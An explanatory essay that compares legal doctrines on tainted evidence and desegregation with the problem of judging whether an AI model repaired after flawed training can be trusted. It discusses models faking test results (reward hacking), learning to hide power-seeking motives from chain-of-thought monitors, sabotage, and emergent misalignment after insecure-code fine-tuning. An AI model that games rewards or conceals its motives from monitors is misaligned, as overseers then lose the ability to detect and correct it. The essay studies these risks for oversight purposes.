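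The Court excluded the second confession by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, considered whether warnings given halfway through could have worked. The four compared the content of the two sessions and considered how thorough the first had been, how much time separated them, whether the place or the officers had changed, and whether the second seemed to continue the first. Seibert had already given a full confession when the same officer resumed in the same place, so she could hardly have believed that she still had a real choice about whether to talk.

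Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote but would have applied a narrower test. If police had made an honest mistake, ordinary warnings could cure it, as in *Elstad*. If they had deliberately questioned first and warned later, judges should exclude any related later confession unless police had first taken "curative measures." These had to ensure that a reasonable person in the suspect's place would understand the warning and what it meant to give up the right to silence. For example, police could leave a substantial break in time and circumstances before giving the warning, or they could explain that prosecutors probably couldn't use the earlier confession, which would correct the specific false belief that the improper questioning had encouraged.

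Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, objected to making the cure depend on the officer's intentions. She argued that two suspects questioned identically would have the same experience even if one officer forgot the warning and the other withheld it on purpose, because an officer's private thoughts could not affect how freely a suspect spoke. She also pointed out that judges may examine the same facts for different reasons. For example, a long break between sessions might show that a suspect understood her rights, or that excluding her confession would do little to deter the police.

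Her argument separates the causal question about a repaired model from the question of fairness. *It's Time to Confess That Brown v. Illinois Isn't Working*, a law review article, similarly separates the concern that a confession may be false from the concern that the police obtained it unfairly. The three *Brown* factors combine evidence about causes with a judgment about misconduct, so a developer that borrowed them would have to separate the two.

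### The three factors applied to a model

Time matters in confession cases because a suspect can use it to calm down, take advice and reconsider, though even then a court may give it little weight, as in *Taylor*. Time alone doesn't change a model, and a checkpoint stored for two years will behave exactly as it did on the day it was saved. The nearest equivalent for a model is the training it has had since the flaw. The amount of that training is a poor guide by itself, because months of training on arithmetic would give a model no chance to fake test results. A better measure is how much of the training gave the fault a chance to appear and be corrected.

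For a model, an intervening circumstance would be a later change that came from something independent of the flaw. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model that learned to cheat, using answers the model wrote itself and a grader with the same blind spot as the original grader. This resembles the warrant in *Taylor*, because the flawed process produced the materials for the repair. New examples from people who never used the flawed model or its grader would be more independent, though they might still fail to remove the fault.

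Kagan's foreseeability test makes less sense for the causal question, because safety training that a developer had always planned could remove a flaw just as well as training added in an emergency. Foreseeability still matters to the question of fairness, because a developer that expects routine training to excuse any earlier flaw has less reason to prevent flaws.

The purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct also bear mainly on the fairness question. If two developers trained identical models with the same faulty grader, one by accident and the other knowingly, the resulting weights would be the same. But the developer's conduct can be evidence of what else may be wrong. The majority in *Strieff* relied partly on the misconduct being an isolated slip. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's repeated exposure of its models' reasoning to scoring code don't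 show that either company meant any harm, but they make it harder to treat the flaw as isolated and are a reason to look for related faults. Powell's sliding scale could be useful here. A developer might need an outside examination of the model after a serious breach, but only its usual tests after a minor one.

A standard round of safety training is much like the bare warning in *Brown*. Developers give it to nearly every model, so it is little evidence that a flawed model's particular fault has been fixed. But *Elstad* suggests that an ordinary step like this can be enough when it supplies exactly what was missing and the original lapse was fairly innocent.

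Souter's comparison of the two sessions is harder to apply to AI models. In *Seibert*, the overlap between the sessions counted against the second confession because it made the second session seem like a continuation of the first. When a developer repairs a model, some overlap with the original training may be necessary, because further training must reach the situations in which the model learned to misbehave. But too much overlap could teach the model to behave well only in those situations, so the developer would need to test it on different tasks.

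The comparison is weakest where the law relies on free will. Wong Sun's confession was admissible largely because he went home and later chose to come back, which gave the confession a new cause that didn't come from the agents who had arrested him. The developer, not the model, chooses the model's further training, and that training adjusts the same weights that the flawed process shaped. *Strieff* made clear that attenuation doesn't always require a free choice by the defendant, but the warrant in that case also came from outside the illegal stop. When a developer repairs its own model, it usually designs the repair, chooses the data and decides when to stop, much as the police in *Brown* made the illegal arrest and then gave the warning that was supposed to cure it.

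## How can anyone show that a flaw made no difference?

A prosecutor who argues attenuation accepts that the illegal act helped produce the evidence. Sometimes the prosecutor can argue instead that the act made no difference, because the police also got the evidence lawfully or were about to. A developer can likewise argue that a model would have turned out the same without the flaw in its training, so there is nothing to repair.

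These arguments depend on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to prove. It therefore matters who has to prove it and how convincingly. The side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is unclear, and the standard of proof is how strong its evidence must be. American courts often use the "preponderance of the evidence" standard, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a stricter standard.

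### The same evidence from a lawful source

The rule about independent sources comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silverthorne Lumber Co., Inc. v. United States* (1920). Federal officials arrested Frederick Silverthorne and his father. While the men were in custody, officials went to their company's office without legal authority and took all the books and papers they could find. A judge ordered the government to return the originals, but prosecutors had already used what they learned to draw up a new indictment. They then served subpoenas for the same papers. When the company refused, the trial court fined it $250 and ordered Frederick to jail until he complied.

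The Supreme Court reversed that judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could not use what it had learned from its own wrong to demand the papers through regular legal procedure. But prosecutors could still prove the facts in the papers if they learned of those facts from an independent source. The government could not rely on the fact that it might have got the papers lawfully, because it had not done so. Holmes set no burden or standard of proof.

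In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Court applied the rule to things that federal agents saw during an illegal search and later seized with a warrant. The agents had watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston and out again. After officers stopped the vehicles and found marijuana in them, agents forced open the warehouse door, saw burlap-wrapped bales, and left without touching them. About eight hours later they obtained a warrant and seized 270 bales. Their application for the warrant did not mention the first entry.

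The Court held, by four votes to three, that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was genuinely independent of the first. The government had to convince the trial court that the agents would have asked for a warrant even if they had never entered, and that nothing they learned inside had affected the magistrate's decision to issue one. The Court called this burden onerous but named no standard of proof. It sent the case back because the trial judge had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway.

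Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, doubted that a judge could check such a claim. The agents had not discussed a warrant before they broke in. The same team carried out both searches, and the only direct evidence of their intentions was their own word. Marshall wanted facts that someone could verify, and he thought the clearest independent source was a separate investigation by officers who knew nothing of the illegal search and found the same evidence lawfully. The majority replied that judges need not believe officers whose assurances are implausible on the facts.

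The justices also disagreed about which imaginary case to compare with the real one. Marshall asked whether the agents would have come back with a warrant if they had broken in and found nothing. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected that comparison and asked what the agents would have done if they had never broken in.

### A search that was already under way

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the police had no independent source for the evidence, but they were close to finding it lawfully. Ten-year-old Pamela Powers had disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, in 1968. A suspect named Williams surrendered in Davenport, about 160 miles away, and the police agreed not to question him on the drive back. On the way, a detective told him that snow might soon hide the girl's body and that her parents deserved to give her a Christian burial. Williams then led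 the police to the body. In an earlier case, the Court had held that the detective's appeal amounted to questioning and violated Williams's right to a lawyer.

That day, about 200 volunteers had been searching for the girl. The organiser suspended the search at about 3 p.m., when it seemed that Williams might help. One team was then two and a half miles from the body. The organiser had divided maps of two counties into a grid, and he testified that he would have done the same with the next county, where the body lay. He had told the teams to check culverts, and the body was beside one. According to testimony, the teams would have needed another three to five hours to find it. Freezing weather would have preserved the body, so the medical evidence would have been essentially the same.

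The Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence about the body. They had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the police would inevitably have found the body lawfully, but not that the detective had acted in good faith. The Court wanted to leave the police in the same position as if they had obeyed the law.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result. He stressed that the illegal questioning had created the uncertainty about whether the searchers would have succeeded, so the prosecution had to resolve it with proof or lose. Justice William Brennan, joined by Marshall, would have required the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, because a judge who applies this exception has to decide what would have happened, whereas with an independent source the police actually got the evidence lawfully.

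### Evidence against a witness with immunity

The Court was stricter in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), which concerned testimony compelled by the government. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. A federal law allowed courts to override a refusal by granting immunity, which meant that prosecutors could not use the testimony, or anything they derived from it, against the witness. The witnesses in this case still refused, arguing that prosecutors could exploit compelled testimony in ways nobody could trace, for example by following up a name.

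The Court upheld the law but gave prosecutors a heavy burden. If a defendant shows that he testified under immunity about related matters, prosecutors must prove that all their evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of his testimony. Rebutting the claim of taint is not enough, and the defendant's protection does not depend on the prosecutors' honesty or good faith. The Court did not say whether they must prove independence by a preponderance of the evidence or by some stricter standard.

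### When graders read the reasoning

In the closest AI case to these, both OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly let graders see a model's chain of thought during RL.

*CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI's researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and answers.

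A developer can lose that advantage if a grader reads the reasoning too. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result, then fakes it and gets a low score. It might learn to stop faking results, or only to stop mentioning the faking. In the second case, the fault remains but the developer no longer gets the warning. This can happen even if nobody told the grader to judge the reasoning, because any text given to a language model grader may affect its scores.

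*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that training against the chain of thought mostly affects what a model tends to write down when it doesn't need to. It probably does less to help a model solve a hard problem without writing out the steps. The main harm may therefore be the loss of passing remarks about motives, which a model can easily leave out. Without them, a developer may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident.

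The error that exposed reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes also affected two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent that.

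The same post estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error within a few hours, and suggests reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 samples include none of them is 0.92 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 4,000. An error that affects 0.01% of episodes is much harder to catch this way, because 100 samples would include an affected one only about 1% of the time.

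OpenAI had made the mistake too, although the post praised the company for apparently avoiding it. OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood, whose blog also carried the criticism of Anthropic, was unsure whether the 1.5% referred to all of the model's RL or only part of it, and assumed the worse case, all of it.

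### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

In May 2026 OpenAI published an investigation of the exposure and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing.

OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that they agreed with each other about as often as two graders that couldn't see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of a small change in wording.

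OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It comes from tests that the company introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI has released code and data for many of these tests, so outsiders can repeat some of them on finished models, but not on checkpoints that only OpenAI has.

OpenAI reran the training without the exposure for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the monitorability score did not change. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

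Finally, OpenAI ran separate experiments to find out how much of this kind of training it takes to change a model's reasoning. None of the amounts it tried changed the features it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one of the experiments, the grading affected more samples than it had for any of the released models.

### An effect too rare to notice

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. He said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about the models that learning of the exposure would have caused him. As a made-up example, if the news had raised his estimate of some danger from 1% to 2%, the evidence would lower it to 1.2%. He still thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure had taught the models not to mention ambitions for power or other worrying things in their reasoning.

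OpenAI's comparison of graders was not sensitive enough to rule out that seeing the reasoning affected scores. As the reviewer explains, two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time even if neither sees the reasoning. If seeing the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, OpenAI might not notice. A more useful measure would be the average difference between scores with and without the reasoning, divided by how much scores normally vary.

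The reviewer uses a hypothetical case to show how every measure could miss an effect. In it, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts that reach the affected grader, and the grader lowers the score only for those attempts. Over time, the model stops mentioning the desire but still has it. Its monitorability score doesn't change because the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

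Very few attempts are involved. Of every 10 million training attempts, 1.5%, or 150,000, would reach the affected grader. In 0.1% of those, or 150, the model would mention wanting power and get a lower score. That is 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts. The review gives this as 1.5e-4, or 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The larger figure would be correct if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores.

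This matters because the reviewer argues that companies now do so much RL that even 1.5 in 10,000 of it could exceed the amount in almost any published research on how training damages monitorability. He guesses that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens, so that share would be 1.5 billion. With the corrected figure for his example, it would be 150 million, which is still a lot of text but makes the comparison with published research less certain.

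The calculation also assumes that weak pressure over many attempts has the same total effect as strong pressure over a few. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this, but thought the companies' own RL teams probably knew much more. OpenAI's experiments provide some evidence, which he found persuasive for the features OpenAI measured, but a rare habit of mentioning bad motives might change at a different rate.

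A developer could look for this effect directly. If a model mentions wanting power in 0.1% of attempts, someone who reads 3,000 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. OpenAI's staff or automated monitors may have checked enough attempts to rule this out. The staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even if the scenario were true, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful plan, because the model would only have stopped mentioning its motive. The main loss would be evidence that the model had bad motives. The reviewer also thought that other parts of training could easily damage monitorability more than this small amount of accidental grading. For example, rewarding a model for how its answers look can change how it writes its reasoning.

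### What each piece of evidence would prove

Comparing the graders is like asking, as in *Murray*, whether anything the agents saw in the warehouse had influenced the magistrate. If the graders had completely ignored the reasoning, letting them see it could not have changed the model's training. OpenAI showed only that any influence was small. That is probably enough to show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the exposure had no large effect.

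The steady monitorability score is weaker evidence because it compares the model with earlier versions of itself, not with a model trained without the flaw. The score might have risen without the exposure, so a steady score could hide some damage. On its own, this evidence might not meet even the preponderance standard.

OpenAI's separate experiments are more like the search in *Nix*, because both support a prediction about something that never happened. The prediction in *Nix* was convincing because the searchers were nearby and had been told to search the right kind of place. OpenAI's experiments mostly used more affected samples than the real training did, but they didn't test for the rare remarks Redwood was concerned about. They could meet the preponderance standard for the features they measured, but they prove little about features they didn't measure.

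For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the combined evidence probably meets the preponderance standard and may even be clear and convincing. Redwood's reviewer thought there was about a 3% chance that the model had learned to hide worrying motives. But a court that applies the preponderance standard accepts a substantial risk of being wrong, and a developer may not want to take even a 3% risk with a model that many people use.

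OpenAI's evidence would not satisfy a rule like the one in *Kastigar*, because prosecutors under that rule cannot rely on their own good faith and OpenAI's case depends partly on trust. Redwood's reviewer wrote that the post looked very reasonable if he assumed the best about what OpenAI had left out, but was "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed that the company reported selectively. He had found it hard to assess some key claims until OpenAI added information in response to his questions.

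A developer could publish more, but it would still struggle to show that anything in the model was wholly independent of the flaw. Prosecutors can sometimes trace a document or a witness to a source that had nothing to do with the testimony. But in a model, the affected attempts and the sound ones adjust the same weights, so the developer can't point to weights that came only from the sound attempts.

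### Why a clean rerun is the best proof

A clean rerun avoids this problem. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the error, repeats the training correctly and compares the two models. The second model shows how the first would have turned out without the flaw, so the developer doesn't have to predict it. This is closer to an independent source than to the unfinished search in *Nix*. For GPT-5.4 Instant, the rerun could provide clear and convincing evidence that the exposure had no large effect on the monitorability score. It is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was trained differently.

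The developer has to choose the comparison carefully, as the justices' disagreement in *Murray* suggests. To find out what the exposure did, it should train a second model with the reasoning hidden from the graders and everything else the same. If it removed the affected tasks instead, the second model would also lack the practice they provided, and that might account for any difference between the models.

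Chance is another difficulty. Two RL runs with the same settings can produce somewhat different models, because a model's attempts are partly random. One rerun can reveal a large effect, but the developer may need several to tell a small effect from ordinary variation.

A rerun also reveals only the differences that the developer measures. If the exposure had taught GPT-5.4 Instant to stop mentioning a rare motive, both versions might still get the same monitorability score. But OpenAI could give both versions the same thousands of tasks and count how often each mentioned such a motive. A fault that both versions inherited from an earlier model would not show up as a difference.

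The drawback is cost, because a flaw that runs through the whole RL stage requires the developer to pay for that stage again, possibly several times. An error near the end of training, such as the smaller one that affected Opus 4.6, would be much cheaper to check because the developer could start from a late checkpoint.

A developer that reruns the training at full scale also gets a model it could release in place of the flawed one. If the new model is as capable, the developer has little reason to defend the old one. A rerun is therefore most useful as proof when people already depend on the flawed model, or when the developer can repeat the training on a smaller scale and has good reason to think the result applies to the full-sized model.

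## How do courts judge an institution that has dropped a discriminatory practice?

Unlike illegally obtained evidence that a judge admits, a model keeps acting after its developer clears it, and its flawed training may still affect how it acts. In that respect it resembles a school board that used to separate children by race, or a state that still enforces a voting law it first passed to keep Black people from voting. American courts have spent decades deciding when such institutions have really abandoned an old practice.

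### Two schools in New Kent County

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states could not run separate schools for Black and white children. Rural New Kent County, Virginia, kept doing so for another decade. It had one school for each race, although Black and white families lived throughout the county. In August 1965, five months after opponents of segregation sued, the school board adopted a "freedom of choice" plan that let pupils pick either school. After three years, no white child had chosen the Black school, and 85% of the Black children still attended it.

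The board argued that it had done its duty because every child could now choose either school. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County* (1968) that opening both schools to everyone was only a beginning. The board needed a plan that realistically promised to work immediately. If a more promising method was available, the board had to explain why it preferred a less effective one. The trial court was to keep supervising the board until state-imposed segregation was completely gone.

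The Court also observed that segregation in the county extended beyond the student bodies to faculty, staff, transport, extracurricular activities and facilities. For example, the county ran 11 buses to one school and 10 to the other along overlapping routes. Judges in later cases used these six areas, known as the *Green* factors, as a checklist.

### When supervision can end

Oklahoma City's school board kept its schools segregated for 65 years. In 1972 a federal judge ordered it to bus children between neighbourhoods, and it complied. In 1985 the board sent the younger children back to schools near their homes, saying that young Black children had to travel too far. Under the new plan, 11 of the city's 64 elementary schools would be more than 90% Black, and 22 would have almost no Black pupils.

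An appeals court held that the 1972 order still bound the board unless it could show a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. In *Board of Ed. of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard as too strict, by five votes to three. A judge could end the order if the board had complied with it in good faith and had eliminated the vestiges, or remaining effects, of past discrimination "to the extent practicable." The majority reasoned that federal supervision had always been temporary and that local people should regain control of their schools. A judge did not have to believe a board's promise to behave, but could observe its conduct over years of compliance.

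Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, gave more weight to the board's history. After a judge struck down one of its transfer policies in the 1960s, the board adopted another with virtually the same effect. Marshall would have kept the order in force as long as one-race schools persisted and the board had feasible ways to avoid them. The majority left the trial court to decide whether the city's segregated housing was a vestige of the old school system. In *Dowell v. Bd. of Educ. of Oklahoma City Pub. Sch.* (1991), the trial court concluded that the board had met both parts of the test and that the order should end.

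### One area at a time

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Freeman v. Pitts* in 1992. The case was about DeKalb County, Georgia, a suburb of Atlanta. Between 1969, when a judge ordered the county to desegregate its schools, and 1986, Black pupils' share of enrollment rose from 5.6% to 47%. Most of the growth was in the south of the county, and half of all Black pupils ended up in schools that were more than 90% Black.

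The trial judge found that people moving house, not the school system, had caused this imbalance. The judge stopped supervising student assignment, transport, facilities and extracurricular activities but kept control over the assignment of teachers and principals, spending, and the quality of education. An appeals court reversed part of that ruling because it wanted the county to satisfy all six *Green* factors at the same time for several years.

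The Supreme Court held that a judge could release a school system from court control in stages. Before giving up control of one area, the judge should consider whether the system had fully complied there, whether it had shown good faith towards the whole order, and whether keeping control would help to fix other areas, since fixing a problem in one area might require acting on another. The Court sent the case back for more findings, partly because the trial judge had found only that the system had not acted in bad faith, which might fall short of a positive commitment to comply.

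The Court also required a real causal link between a present imbalance and the original violation. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought judges could rarely identify such a link. Public and private decisions had both shaped DeKalb County's schools, so judges could only guess how segregated the schools would have been without one of those causes. Unlike a court, an AI developer can sometimes check what would have happened by retraining the model without the flaw.

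### Neutral rules that keep an old effect

In *United States v. Fordice* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Mississippi's eight public universities, five founded for white students and three for Black students. In the mid-1980s, more than 99% of the state's white students still attended the historically white universities, and 71% of its Black students attended the historically Black ones. Mississippi argued that its rules were now neutral and that students could choose freely among the universities.

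The Court held that Mississippi had to do more than adopt neutral rules. It also had to reform policies traceable to the old system that still contributed to segregation, unless it had a sound educational reason for them or could not practicably eliminate them. The state had the burden of proof.

One such policy was a minimum score of 15 on the ACT, a college entrance test. Three of the white universities had introduced it in 1963, when the average score was 18 for white students and 7 for Black students. In the 1970s the state gave a new reason for the minimum, that too many students arrived unprepared. The Court called this a "midpassage justification" and found that it did not make the policy less suspect. In 1985, 72% of white high-school seniors scored at least 15, but fewer than 30% of Black seniors did. The gap in school grades was much narrower, yet Mississippi did not consider grades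 for automatic admission.

A developer could keep part of a flawed process in the same way. Suppose one team writes a grader that penalises a model for reporting its own errors, to make the team's results look better. A later team keeps the penalty because it makes answers shorter. The second team's reason may be honest, but the penalty would still train the model to hide errors.

### Voting bans that states passed again

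Many American states bar people convicted of certain crimes from voting. The Constitution allows this, but a state may not choose the crimes in order to exclude voters of one race. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Supreme Court struck down a ban that Alabama had adopted in 1901. The challengers had to prove that race was a substantial or motivating factor, and Alabama then had to show that it would have adopted the ban anyway. Judges had already removed some of the most blatantly racist items from Alabama's list, but that did not make the rest constitutional. The Court left open whether such a law would be valid if a state passed it again for a legitimate reason. Several appeals courts have since decided that it would be, including the Fifth Circuit in *Harness v. Watson* (2022).

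One was the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. Florida had adopted a voting ban in 1868 and a revised one in a new constitution a century later. The court held in 2005 that the second adoption "conclusively demonstrates" that Florida would have passed the ban without a racist motive, as quoted by the legal news site JURIST in *Ruling on FL law denying voting rights of convicted felons [11th Circuit]* (2005). Judge Rosemary Barkett dissented in *Thomas Johnson v. Governor of the State of FL*, objecting that the majority had asked only about the current law and that this framing dictated the answer.

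The Supreme Court made such laws harder to challenge in *Abbott v. Perez* (2018), which concerned a map of voting districts that Texas adopted in 2013. A lower court had required Texas to prove that it had purged the taint of an earlier map. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that past discrimination does not shift the burden of proof and that judges should presume a legislature acted in good faith. But as the Fifth Circuit noted, Texas had largely followed a map developed by a court rather than simply readopting its old one.

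*Harness* was closer to simple readoption. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 took the vote away from people convicted of crimes that its drafters associated with Black people, but not from people convicted of murder or rape. Voters removed burglary from the list in 1950 and added murder and rape in 1968, but the other eight original crimes stayed. The majority held that the 1968 vote replaced the whole provision, because the ballot set out the full amended text. It also relied on reviews in the 1980s by a state task force and the legislature, which left the list unchanged.

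Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod disagreed. Voters never had a chance to reject the eight crimes, because a vote against the 1968 amendment would have kept the old provision. In her view, Mississippi had not re-enacted that part of its law, so the original intent still counted against it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

Her objection also applies to how a developer approves a repair. Suppose a company finds that it added 100 environments without review. It replaces two and asks a committee to approve or reject the revised set as a whole. If rejection would only bring back the original 100, the committee's approval is poor evidence that the other 98 are sound.

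The judges in *Harness* also disagreed about how to measure the ban's effect. Judge James Ho thought it had no discriminatory effect, because it did not exclude Black voters at a higher rate than a ban on all felons would. The challengers wanted to compare the people who had lost the vote with Mississippi's whole population. A developer similarly has to choose what to compare a repaired model with. The model might cheat no more often than the company's other models, but all of them might cheat too often.

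### Purging a taint or laundering it

Most of these voting cases depend on what lawmakers intended. In *Discriminatory Taint* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2022), W. Kerrel Murray proposes looking for taint in continuity, an objective relationship between an earlier policy and a later, similar one. Continuity could reveal a constitutional problem even if nobody now has a bad motive, and could help distinguish removing a taint from only appearing to remove it. One of Murray's examples is Louisiana, which for racist reasons adopted a law allowing non-unanimous jury verdicts, then reaffirmed it 76 years later for neutral reasons.

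The majority in *Harness* rejected an argument of this kind as a "sins of the father" contention. If a policy's origins counted against every later version, a legislature with good reasons for the same policy might struggle to adopt it. In *America's Racial Stain*, an essay on taint arguments and the limits of constitutional law, Louis Michael Seidman (2022) is pessimistic for another reason, and he sees more promise in political persuasion outside the courts.

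Continuity is easier to apply to a model than intent is. A developer can list what a repaired model shares with the flawed one, such as its starting weights, training text and graders. A model repaired by further training shares a great deal with the flawed one, much more than a new model trained on new data would. But shared parts are not necessarily faulty, so the list is mainly useful for deciding what to check.

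### Misconduct before a petition against a union

American labour law has a test that focuses on causes. Workers sometimes petition to remove their union after their employer has broken the law, for example by threatening the union's supporters. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such disputes, then has to decide whether the misconduct tainted the petition. In *Master Slack Corp.* (1984), most of the workers had signed a petition against their union, but the employer had not remedied violations from an earlier case.

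The board considers four factors:

- how much time passed between the violations and the petition
- what the violations were, including whether they were likely to have a lasting effect on employees
- whether they tended to turn employees against the union
- how they affected morale, organising and union membership

Unlike the test for confessions, this test has no separate factor for how blameworthy the wrongdoer was. The law firm Littler reads a 2019 ruling to mean that an employer's violations undermine its decision to stop recognising a union only if they caused the workers to reject the union. The National Labor Relations Board has also held that officials should not find a causal link without a hearing. The employer in that case had allegedly changed its health coverage, and the relevant facts included how many workers had to pay more and how much more.

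Time does not always cure the misconduct. After Overnite Transportation committed serious violations in a nationwide campaign, the NLRB found that the violations were still having a coercive effect when workers filed their petitions. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, explained that if an employer unlawfully starts or drives a petition, the board presumes the petition is tainted and does not apply the four factors.

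A developer could make the same distinction when it weighs evidence that a repair worked. If the flawed model helped write or score the tests, the developer should presume the results are unreliable. If the flaw was in an unrelated part of training, it could first look for signs that the flaw had affected the tests.

### What a developer would have to show

Under *Dowell*, a developer would need a record of compliance over time. The record would have to cover the company as well as the model, since repairing the model is not enough if the company still ignores warnings. A month of varied work would add more to the record than a year of the same task, because the developer would see the model in more situations. The record would be weaker if the model had always worked under close supervision, because its behavior might change once supervision ended, just as Oklahoma City's schools became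 more segregated again after the board stopped busing younger children. If the developer trained the model further, it would need to check that the old record still applied.

*Green* and *Fordice* would require a developer that removed a bad reward to search for specific remnants in the tasks, graders and training text that came from the same process, and in any later models trained on the flawed model's answers. For example, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the company removed the reward that caused the habit. The developer would also have to justify a weak remedy if a better one was available. It might have to explain, for instance, why it added a filter instead of going back to a clean checkpoint.

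*Freeman* would allow release in stages. OpenAI's plan to re-enable its quarantined models one use at a time, under restrictions, resembles this. But a school system can reassign teachers without changing its bus routes, while a model uses the same weights for every task, so a fault that appears when it writes code might also affect its advice. It would therefore be safer to base the stages on how much harm the model could do and how closely people check its work, not just on which subjects it has passed tests in. A developer must also be able to reverse each stage. People can sue a school board again if it returns to discrimination, but a company cannot recall published weights.

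### Remnants that nobody can practicably remove

The main objection to borrowing these tests is that "to the extent practicable" allows some remnants of discrimination to stay. Even Marshall, who wanted a stricter rule in *Dowell*, would have required only feasible steps from the board. That makes sense for schools, because children need to go to school somewhere, a city cannot discard its school system and start again, and permanent supervision by a judge would take control away from local people.

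A developer usually has no comparable need to use a particular model. It can keep the model in storage, restrict it to research or train another. A remnant could also be far more dangerous than the objection implies. A model that sabotages its work once in 100,000 tasks might still do it many times a day if enough people use it. A developer can reasonably stop trying to repair a model when further repair is impracticable. If all that remains is a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, it may also be reasonable to release the model. But if a serious danger remains, the developer's inability to do more does not justify releasing it.

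## Does later training remove a bad disposition or confine it to certain contexts?

A developer has to know what remains of a flaw after a repair before deciding whether to tolerate it. A common repair is further training on good examples. Researchers have tested how well this works by deliberately giving models a flaw and then trying to train it away.

### A model trained to write insecure code

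In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python. The code in every answer had a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers then asked the model questions on other subjects, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and what it would do if it ruled the world.

Some of the model's answers were much worse than careless code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of the answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts hinted at programming.

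A model trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when users in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley's team suggested that such a request can explain the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

The effect is real but less general than the 20% figure suggests. That figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). That paper reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of the 12 open models tested, both very large.

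### A quick repair

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features, and checked which became more active after bad training.

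One feature that stood out responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made such answers rarer in the badly trained models. Several other influential features related to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give them. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, which would explain why the fault spreads. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar change in other models, where features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play rose while those for refusal and empathy fell.

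Wang's team then repaired the insecure-code model by training it on secure code, four examples at a time. The misalignment had taken 6,000 examples to create, but it seemed to disappear after 35 steps, or fewer than 150 examples. Only 0.1% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

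The bad disposition may not have vanished completely. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers thought that training on a different subject might mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour without reversing what the model had learned. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models on data that was 5% bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

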